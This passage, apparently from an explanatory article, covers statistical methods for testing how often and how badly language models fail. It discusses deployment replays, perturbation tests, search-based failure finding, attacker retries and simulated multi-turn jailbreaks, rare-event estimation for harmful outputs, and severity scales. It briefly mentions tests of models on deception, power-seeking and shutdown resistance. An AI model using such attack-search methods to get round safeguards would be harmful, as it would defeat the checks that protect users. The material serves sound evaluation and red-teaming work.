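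Some weaknesses would remain even with perfect software. Operating profiles change, and failure rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. False alarms also matter when failures are this rare, because one wrongly flagged reply in 10,000 would add 10 apparent failures per 100,000, close to the measured rate for violence. The same false alarms would raise both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two would agree more closely than they should. OpenAI also says the method can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still uses red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

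### Public conversations as a substitute

Testers outside OpenAI can't see ChatGPT's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

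The error was less than a factor of about 11 for 95% of the estimates. Williams and colleagues, who used three of the models, found that estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models would fail less often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. They are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not for a company to tell whether its new version is slightly worse than the old one.

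The estimation errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. These six mostly concern work with tools, such as misstating a tool's results. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Almost none involve long tasks with tools, so the data provides little evidence about failures that depend on such tasks.

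Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, though that reasoning helps a grader recognise deception. Hiding it raised the average error in the deception-related categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

### Changing one feature at a time

Logs are useful for measuring how often a system fails, but less useful for finding out why. If split refunds often go wrong, the voucher may be the cause, but those requests may also be longer than others or come from customers who are already annoyed. A tester can separate these explanations with controlled perturbation, which means changing one feature of a request while keeping the right answer the same, then comparing the failure rates of the two versions. For example, adding three sentences about the customer's holiday makes the request longer without changing the correct refund.

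*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied this to 100 grade-school maths problems. An LLM wrote variants of each problem at five levels of severity, and automatic checks removed those that altered the problem in the wrong way. This left 4,473 tests in seven families. Six families keep the right answer the same, while the seventh makes the problem unanswerable, and the model should say so.

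Golsefid tested four older models and recorded a collapse when accuracy fell below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. The table shows the lowest severity at which this happened in the six families that keep the answer:

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | never | never | never | never |
| Formatting | never | never | never | never |
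| Typos and noise | never | never | never | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | never | never | 1 | never |
| Padding | never | never | 3 | never |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The two stronger models withstood everything except the most forceful conflicting instructions, which are written to look like commands from an administrator. Golsefid counts the original answer as right in these cases. That makes sense if the extra text comes from a stranger's document, but it is less clearly right if the user typed it.

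When a problem was unanswerable because information was missing, the four models recognised this 92% to 95% of the time. When the problem had an impossible premise, three of them objected only 7% or 8% of the time and calculated an answer in most other cases. Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, objected 47% of the time. The prompt asked every model for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, although the models still noticed when information was missing.

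The study also shows that a change in the mix of tests can easily look like an effect of severity. Averaged over all seven families, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5. But level 5 contains all the problems with impossible premises, which o4-mini nearly always gets wrong, and its accuracy never collapsed under severe rewording, noise or padding. Golsefid ran each variant only once, so the averages are more informative than any single problem that went from right to wrong.

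Perturbation measures the rates in the weighted sum but not the shares. Zhao cites an experiment in which harmless changes to the prompt's format moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an old model, by up to 76 percentage points. The number of failures this causes depends on how many people use the bad formats. Results also may not carry over between tasks, since rewording did hurt several models on the web-research questions that Rabanser and colleagues used.

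### Searching for inputs that fail

Perturbation works best when the tester already has a feature in mind. Otherwise there may be too many combinations to try. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, counted 11.7 million for requests to an in-car navigation assistant, using features such as the type of place, the customer's politeness, and missing or misheard words. Their program, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, searches for the combinations that cause failures:

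1. It picks 20 combinations at random, and an LLM turns each into a request, such as "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
2. The assistant answers each request, and a grader scores the answers.
3. The program favours the requests with the worst scores, swaps features between them and changes a few at random. An Italian restaurant and a German bar might become an Italian bar and a German restaurant.
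4. It tests the new requests and repeats the process until time runs out.

This method found on average 2.5 times as many failures as other automatic methods in tests of navigation assistants and of LLMs' responses to harmful requests. The researchers sorted the failures of BMW's own assistant into nine types. In one, the words "Schau me please a bar" made the assistant switch to German. In another, it showed the driver internal text about applying a payment filter. An experienced tester judged all nine types realistic and most of the failures highly severe. Two of the types, including the display of internal text, had not come up in earlier testing.

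A search that rewards only failure can spend its time on many versions of the same one. In a later study, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, also rewarded requests for differing from earlier failures. They ran more than a million tests on 18 combinations of system and model. These are the averages for BMW's navigation assistant, where the last column compares equal-sized samples of failures:

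| Method | Failures found per search | Share of failure groups covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 196 | 94% |
| Search with the best diversity method | 147 | 99% |
| Random testing | 125 | 94% |

Diversifying the search reduced the number of failures found but increased the number of kinds. Across all the systems, however, random testing and the diversified search each covered 78% of the groups. Searching therefore helps mainly by finding more failures, and it doesn't always do that. On a BMW prototype that controls windows, lights and heating, the researchers report a significant advantage over random testing with only one of three models, GPT-4o. Even with GPT-4o, one of the diversified searches averaged 278 failures, compared with 281 for random testing.

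### Why a search's failure rate is not a rate in use

In the first STELLAR study, between 24% and 80% of the search's requests failed, depending on the system and model. These rates are far higher than a driver should expect, because the search chooses requests similar to ones that have already failed and so tests mostly under the worst conditions.

Random testing doesn't measure the failure rate in actual use either, because it picks features without regard to how often they occur in drivers' requests. Slang and misheard words therefore turn up far more often in the tests than in ordinary speech. Importance sampling could correct this if the tester knew how common each combination of features is in use. Correcting a search this way is much harder, because the chance of picking a given request keeps changing with the results so far.

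The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. Under the scoring rule for navigation, a relevant answer could fail just for being very wordy. The grader also made mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.71 out of 1 on the navigation answers. F1 combines the share of the grader's flags that are correct with the share of real failures it catches. A search for bad scores will therefore find requests where the grader wrongly fails the answer, as well as requests the assistant gets wrong.

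### Confirming a suspected trigger

A request may fail once by chance. If 1,000 requests each have a 2% probability of failing, regardless of wording, running each one once produces about 20 failures. A tester who studies those 20 will probably find something that several have in common, such as a missing question mark. Running the 20 again would produce 0.4 failures on average. In BMW's assistant, one of the nine failure types was a failed call to the server, which may have been unrelated to what the driver said.

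Checking many features makes false triggers more likely. If a tester checks 20 irrelevant features and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 64%, assuming the checks are independent.

As with a suspected regression, the tester can check a suspected trigger with fresh runs. Repeating the original request shows whether the model often fails on that request. To show that the feature itself triggers failures, the tester also needs new requests, each in two versions that differ only in that feature.

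For example, a tester writes 60 new requests and runs each once with the feature and once without it. In 10 pairs only the run with the feature fails, in 1 pair only the run without it fails, and in 1 pair both fail. If the feature made no difference, a split of at least 10 to 1 in that direction would happen about 0.6% of the time, so this is good evidence of a trigger. The failure rate is 18% with the feature and 3% without it. If 1% of real requests have the feature, it adds about 0.15 percentage points to the failure rate in use. The tester should calculate these rates from the new runs only. The original runs exaggerate the effect because the tester noticed the feature only because it had coincided with failures in them.

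### When an attacker chooses the input

A request that makes up one in a million ordinary messages adds almost nothing to the failure rate in use, even if the system fails on it half the time. But someone who wants the system to fail can send that request every time. The operating profile of ordinary users therefore doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed, and Zhao treats security separately from reliability for this kind of reason.

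Attackers can also try again, so the relevant figure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts makes the system fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, pass@100 is 63%. A report that gives only the 1% makes the system look much safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

As with assistants A and B, the average success rate alone isn't enough to predict how many goals an attacker will achieve. When 1% of attempts succeed across 100 harmful goals, an attacker who tries each goal 100 times would achieve about 63 of them if all are equally hard, but only one if every success comes from the same goal. Testers therefore need to record the results for each goal, the number of attempts, and the methods the attacker may use. The calculation above can underestimate the chances of real attackers, who also learn from refusals and change their approach. An operator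 can limit the number of attempts by blocking accounts that try repeatedly, though this helps less if new accounts are easy to get.

Attacks can also develop over a conversation. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a method that links related prompts in a network and samples conversations from it. The weakest simulated attacker picks prompts independently, a stronger one moves between related prompts, and the strongest adapts its choices as the conversation goes on. For each attacker, the method gives a Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic reply. In one set of cybercrime conversations, the lower limit for DeepSeek-R1, now an old model, was above 70%.

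These limits apply only to the simulated conversations. A high lower limit is still bad news, because real attackers could do the same things as the simulated ones. But they may also find an approach that the simulation doesn't contain, so a low upper limit is less reassuring.

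## Failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test

A failure that happens in one run out of a million will almost certainly not appear in a test of a few thousand runs, but a system with millions of users may produce it every day. If each of n independent runs fails with probability q, the expected number of failures is nq, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n \approx 1-e^{-nq}$$

If the failure probability q is one in a million, a million runs produce one failure on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

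As with assistants A and B, the average failure rate doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Repeating a single prompt would eventually reveal a failure that all prompts share, but almost certainly miss one that only one prompt in a million triggers. Testers therefore need methods for finding rare prompts as well as rare outputs.

### The cost of direct sampling

Measuring a rare failure by running the system repeatedly and counting failures can take millions of runs. For $n$ runs and a failure rate of $q$, the relative standard error of the observed rate is about $1/\sqrt{nq}$. Getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure. At one cent per run, that costs a million dollars for one version of the system. By the rule of three, even showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three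 million runs without a failure. Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations, can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an early paper on this problem, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that when a failure's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n runs nearly always contains no failures. Such a sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

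"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on tiny models with one to four layers, using greedy decoding. The rare event was a random input making one particular token the model's top choice. About 4.3 billion runs established the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method was then limited to 65,536 runs. One kind of method favoured inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected for that bias. Another recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated how often they would reach the levels that produce the token. Both did better than direct sampling, and the first kind did best.

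That approach requires finding inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a given code, but researchers can still estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, uses a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. The forecast starts from each prompt's failure probability, which the paper calls the elicitation probability. Two prompts that both pass a single run may have failure probabilities of 1% and 0.0001%, and this difference helps predict how likely other prompts are to cause failures.

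The method has four steps:

1. Draw m prompts from the distribution expected in use, and measure the failure probability $q_i$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln q_i)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share S of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, the level that about one prompt in n will reach. The score there is $\psi(n) = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and the forecast failure probability is $q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$.

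Any number is a valid score and corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending the line never produces an impossible forecast. When the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the worst failure probability by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives:

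| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Part of the reason to expect a straight line is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main theorems concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable form as the number of draws grows, that form must belong to one of three families. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the share of draws above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line.

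Jones and colleagues rely on an analogy with training to justify using the Gumbel family, because the theorem doesn't show that it is the right one for these scores. As developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. That error is itself the negative logarithm of a probability. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is a little like training for longer, so $\ln(-\ln q)$ for the worst prompt might also fall in a straight line against $\ln n$. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is mainly experimental. The forecasts would eventually be too high if the scores had an upper limit, and too low if their tail were heavier than the Gumbel family allows.

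### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, an LLM wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most tests, a failure meant giving one specific sentence that contained the information, because a program can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence without sampling. Jones and colleagues divided the requests into small test sets and large sets representing real use, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the large set.

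When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all sizes of test set, 72% were. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of a line to the ten highest. These are the average errors, expressed as factors:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest | Bell curve |
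|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure over all prompts | 19 | 330 |

For the average error to be a factor of 47 when 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were very small, though, so even a large factor usually meant a small absolute error.

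The line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A method with no bias would underestimate about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate. For safety, an underestimate is usually the worse mistake because it makes a dangerous system look acceptable.

Defining failure as one fixed sentence is narrow, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts for sets of up to 10,000 requests were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst request in use would be no worse than the worst in the test gave forecasts that were off by a factor of about 3. Checking sampled answers is closer to what a tester wants to know, but even a test of 1,000 requests takes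 at least 100,000 runs.

The method also worked well on inputs not designed to cause trouble. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or legal assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. The forecast for the worst set of instructions was off by a factor of 1.15 on average. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

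### Sampling from a variant that fails more often

Even for a single prompt, measuring the failure probability takes many runs if the model fails only once in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by applying importance sampling to outputs instead of inputs. The tester runs a variant of the model that fails more often, then weights each failure to correct for the difference between the two models.

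For a fixed prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the model produces output x, and V(x) the probability that the variant does. Let y(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The model's failure probability is the total probability of its failing outputs, and multiplying and dividing by V(x) leaves it unchanged:

$$q = \sum_x P(x)\,y(x) = \sum_x V(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{V(x)}\,y(x)$$

The expression on the right is an average over the variant's outputs. The tester can therefore estimate it from k runs of the variant:

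$$\hat q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{V(x_i)}\,y(x_i)$$

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a program with access to both models can calculate each weight. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, if the variant can produce every failing output the model can.

Suppose the model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and the variant gives it once in 5. The weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 runs of the variant, about 100 will fail, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 9% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million runs for the same precision, and 500 direct runs would have a 95% chance of producing no failures.

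Real savings are much smaller because failing outputs differ and their weights vary. Suppose that the model has two kinds of failure:

| | Model | Variant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common failure | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
| Unusual failure | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

The true failure probability is still 0.0001. In 500 runs, the variant will most likely never produce the unusual failure, and the estimate will be about 0.00008, a fifth too low. In about one test out of 20, the unusual failure appears and adds 0.2/500 = 0.0004 to the estimate, making it almost five times the true value. The estimates average out to the correct probability over many tests, even though almost every individual estimate is wrong.

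The variant must therefore stay close to the original model while failing more often. Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one model than the other, the whole answer is about 17,000 times more likely.

In tests on five fairly small open models, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. For example, 500 runs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and saved the most runs where these were rare.

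The comparison used 10,000 direct runs per prompt and left out prompts that never failed in those runs. Ten failures in 10,000 runs are compatible with a true rate between 0.05% and 0.18%, so the reference values are rough. They also can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as the paper's 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The 10,000 direct runs produced a notable result of their own. Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, with no tricks to get around the models' refusals. They compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1:

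| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of harmful requests that got at least one unsafe answer in 10,000, so it doesn't mean that the model usually answers such requests.

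This measure is also sensitive to false alarms. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The grader was a small fine-tuned LLM. Its false alarms probably cluster on certain requests, and many refusals are so plain that a grader would hardly ever flag them. Still, some of the increase may come from the grader, and it's not possible to tell how much from the figures.

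False alarms can cause even larger errors in importance sampling. In the example with one kind of failure, the model gives a safe answer 99.99% of the time and the variant 80% of the time, so a safe answer has a weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one safe answer, the mistake adds 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true failure probability. Comparing the estimate with direct sampling may not reveal the error if both use the same grader. But the tester can catch the false alarms that distort the estimate most by reading the few flagged answers with the largest weights.

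Failure probabilities also changed greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another LLM write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers drew new samples for 100 requests. Over 100 runs per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording therefore shows little about how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

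### Giving more runs to promising partial answers

Splitting methods reach rare failures by breaking one tiny probability into several larger ones. If every failing run has to pass through levels $L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_K$, with the last level being the failure itself, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\cdots\times P(L_K\mid L_{K-1})$$

A program can estimate the probability of a rare failure by dividing the path to it into levels, each closer to failure than the last. It might start 1,000 runs, keep the 100 that have come closest to failing, copy them until it has 1,000 again, and continue. At each level it only has to estimate a probability of about one in ten, and six such levels multiply to about one in a million. However, the copies resemble one another until their paths separate.

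Liu and colleagues use a related method for LLM answers. Suppose a program starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, it puts 98 of them in an ordinary group and 2 in a suspicious group. It then continues 50 answers from each group, dividing the group's total weight equally among them. Each ordinary answer gets a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each suspicious one gets 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 suspicious answers end in failure and no ordinary ones do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%. Every token still comes from the original model, so the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, though good groups make it more precise.

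The main test measured how often a tiny story-writing model continued a children's story with toxic text. About a million direct runs gave an estimated probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With the best grouping, the method needed about half as many runs as direct sampling for the same precision. This grouping was based on the model's internal numbers early in the story and the grader's toxicity score later. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was worse than direct sampling, probably because a story's first few words show little about how it will end.

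Liu and colleagues also tried the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Over repeated tests of 14,336 runs each, its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so by this measure importance sampling didn't reduce the number of runs needed. The model and task differ from those in the original study, but the result suggests that testers may not always get a 10- to 20-fold reduction.

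Their method also helps when a team changes its definition of failure. On another story, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after the runs had finished and reused the same outputs. The new estimates from groups based on the model's internal numbers were within about 2% of the reference at the lowest threshold. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low, because its variant had been chosen to produce the original kind of failure.

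Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, start from a finished answer. At each step, their program cuts the text off at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours unusual text. It then corrects its probability estimates for that preference. They studied how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could with about as many tokens, although doubling the number of steps still changed some of the most extreme estimates substantially. The method needs only the model's outputs, so people without access to its weights could use it.

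Some of the extreme texts contained one syllable repeated dozens of times. The readability formula counts letters per word, so it gave this gibberish a very high score. As with STELLAR, a search for extreme scores also finds the grader's mistakes.

### Scoring an estimate of a tiny probability

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error that works for very small numbers. Squared error doesn't. If the true probability is 10⁻⁹, estimates of 0 and 10⁻⁶ both have a squared error close to zero, though one rules out the failure and the other is 1,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton instead use a score that depends only on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate:

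$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of exactly zero scores infinity, and several methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which a tester normally doesn't have.

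Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite:

$$\int_q^{\hat q}\frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α sets how heavily the score penalizes underestimates. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates count about equally. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's.

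One paper compared its own splitting method with Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method on the same tiny models, using a score that can weight underestimates and overestimates differently. When both kinds of error counted about equally, splitting did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did better because it usually overestimated. The estimates were the same in both comparisons, so a ranking of methods means little without knowing how the score weights each kind of error.

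### From the test to real use

A forecast from the ten riskiest prompts assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the range tested. Suppose that one request in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of not including the phrase, in which case its ten highest failure probabilities would have other causes. A million requests would include about 20 with the phrase and bring about 10 failures that the forecast left out. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest failure probabilities after release, which could show that the fitted line no longer matches the data.

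Their experiments extended forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use requires extending them by six, and the result would be hard to check. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more dependable by training agents whose worst case is easier to forecast. It divides the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that represents real use.

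The test prompts must also resemble those the model receives in use. For each substance, Jones and colleagues had an LLM generate all the requests from one set of instructions, whereas real attackers use many approaches. To test predictions for unseen prompts, Angell and colleagues randomly divided 7,725 rewordings into a test set and a larger set. The predictions were accurate, but rewordings of the same request probably ended up in both sets, which made the task easier than it would be for prompts from new users. *SCARCE* (2026) deals with a more realistic mix of mostly harmless requests and a few hostile ones. It uses splitting, and measures progress by how close a request's numerical representation is to the region where failures occur.

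Many of the models in these studies are far smaller than those in commercial use. Jones and colleagues tested commercial models, Claude 3 and 3.5, but these are now old. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason before replying. They give formulas for extending their method to reasoning models and conversations, but the weights vary more when outputs are long, and an agent may generate many thousands of tokens in one run. Outside testers usually can't calculate the weights for a commercial model because they can't build the variant or see all the token probabilities.

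*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that methods such as those of Wu and Hilton and of Jones and colleagues give estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. That is a serious weakness if a company wants to certify that a failure is rarer than some limit. Even an unbiased method can have this problem. In the example with two kinds of failure, about 95% of tests give an estimate that is too low, and nothing in the results shows this. A tester can repeat the estimate with a different variant, and if the answers disagree, at least one variant is probably missing some failures, but the answers may also agree because both variants miss the same failures.

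## Measuring how severe a failure is

Severity is how much harm a failure does once it has happened. Testers need to know it as well as likelihood, because a failure that happens once in a million runs might be a wrong film title or a fatal overdose. Severity is separate from likelihood, because making overdoses ten times rarer doesn't make the remaining ones less dangerous. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a mistake in a practice algebra problem, which usually does little harm, with a wrong drug dose, which may cause an overdose or delay urgent treatment.

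### Severe, wrong and offensive

Severity also differs from how wrong a text is. If a model writes "5 mg" where the right dose is "0.5 mg", only two characters are missing, but the patient gets ten times the dose. That could be fatal with a blood thinner but harmless with many vitamins. A similar problem arises in measuring the errors of software that reads text from images, because the character error rate, the share of characters it gets wrong, weights every character equally. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) instead has an LLM rate the severity of each error on five levels.

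A text can also be completely wrong and do no harm. If a child asks who lives on the Moon and a model invents a king with a cheese palace, nobody will act on the answer. An invented court ruling is just as false, but a lawyer who cites it may lose a client's case.

Failures can be hard to notice when the answer contains no errors. Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain and asks what to eat for heartburn. The model lists some bland foods but doesn't tell the person to call an ambulance. A grader that checks only whether each statement is true will find nothing wrong. This is harm by omission, where the model leaves out something important, unlike harm by commission, where it recommends something it shouldn't. To catch an omission, the tester has to write down beforehand what a good answer must include.

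A rude reply that told this person to call an ambulance would do far less harm than the polite one. Offence can still be a harm in itself, for example when a model insults a disabled person who asked it for help. The severity then depends on how the insult affects that person, and a politely worded insult may hurt as much as a crude one.

### What severity depends on

The same output can be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another:

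| | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the output? | A pharmacist reads the wrong dose | A worried parent reads it |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | A company reverses a mistaken payment | An agent deletes records that have no backup |
| How many people does it reach? | One customer gets the wrong opening hours | An email sends them to 100,000 customers |
| Does someone check first? | An employee approves each refund | The agent pays at once |

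A tester should count the benefit of a check only once, as either a lower likelihood of failure or a lower severity. Suppose an employee stops nine out of ten wrong refunds. The tester can treat the employee as part of the system and count only the refunds that get through as failures. Or the tester can count every wrong refund the agent proposes as a failure, and note that only a tenth of them do any harm.

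Checks are also less reliable at catching omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), a study of medical advice from LLMs, points out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one to a reader who trusts it. An employee can see that a refund is too large, but needs to know the subject well to notice a missing step.

To rate an output's severity, a tester must state who uses it and what they do with it. The tester also has to decide whether the rating describes the usual result or the worst plausible one. For example, if an output gives a dose ten times too high, most patients might notice and ask about it, but the few who don't could die.

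### Ordered classes and ratio scales

Testers usually sort failures into a few classes of severity. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, use five classes from the World Health Organization (WHO), which in shortened form are:

| Class | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no need for treatment |
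| Mild | Slight or short-lived effects that need minor treatment at most |
| Moderate | More than minimal treatment, a longer hospital stay, or lasting harm |
| Severe | Life-saving or other major treatment, a shorter life, or major permanent harm |
| Death | The incident causes death or brings it forward |

The WHO classes form an ordinal scale, which ranks outcomes but doesn't show how far apart they are. On a ratio scale, such as dollars lost or days in hospital, twice the number means twice the amount. Numbering the classes from 0 to 4 and taking an average treats them as a ratio scale, which assumes that a death is exactly twice as bad as a moderate harm and four times as bad as a mild one.

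The assumption can decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose that each system fails 100 times. One has only moderate failures, while the other has 50 mild and 50 severe ones. The average severity depends on the weight of each class:

| Weights for mild, moderate and severe | All moderate | Half mild, half severe |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 8, 24 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 1, 10, 15 | 10 | 8 |

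All three sets of weights put the classes in the right order, but the first gives the two systems the same score, and the other two give opposite results for which system is worse.

Some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. Let $w_k$ be the weight of class $k$, with $w_0 = 0$ for no harm, and let S be the class of a randomly chosen failure. The average severity is then

$$\sum_{k\ge 1} (w_k - w_{k-1})\,P(S \ge k)$$

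If worse classes have larger weights and one system has a smaller share of its failures at or above every class, each term in its average is smaller, so its average is too. It therefore helps to report what share of failures are at least mild, at least moderate and so on. In the example, all of the first system's failures are moderate or worse, compared with half of the second's, but the second has more failures in the severe class, so we can't tell from these counts alone which system is worse.

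*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* explicitly assumes that the severity levels are equally spaced. Its score is the average of the five levels, weighted by the probability that the LLM grader assigns to each. A grader that assigns 50% each to levels 1 and 3 therefore produces the same score as one that assigns 100% to level 2.

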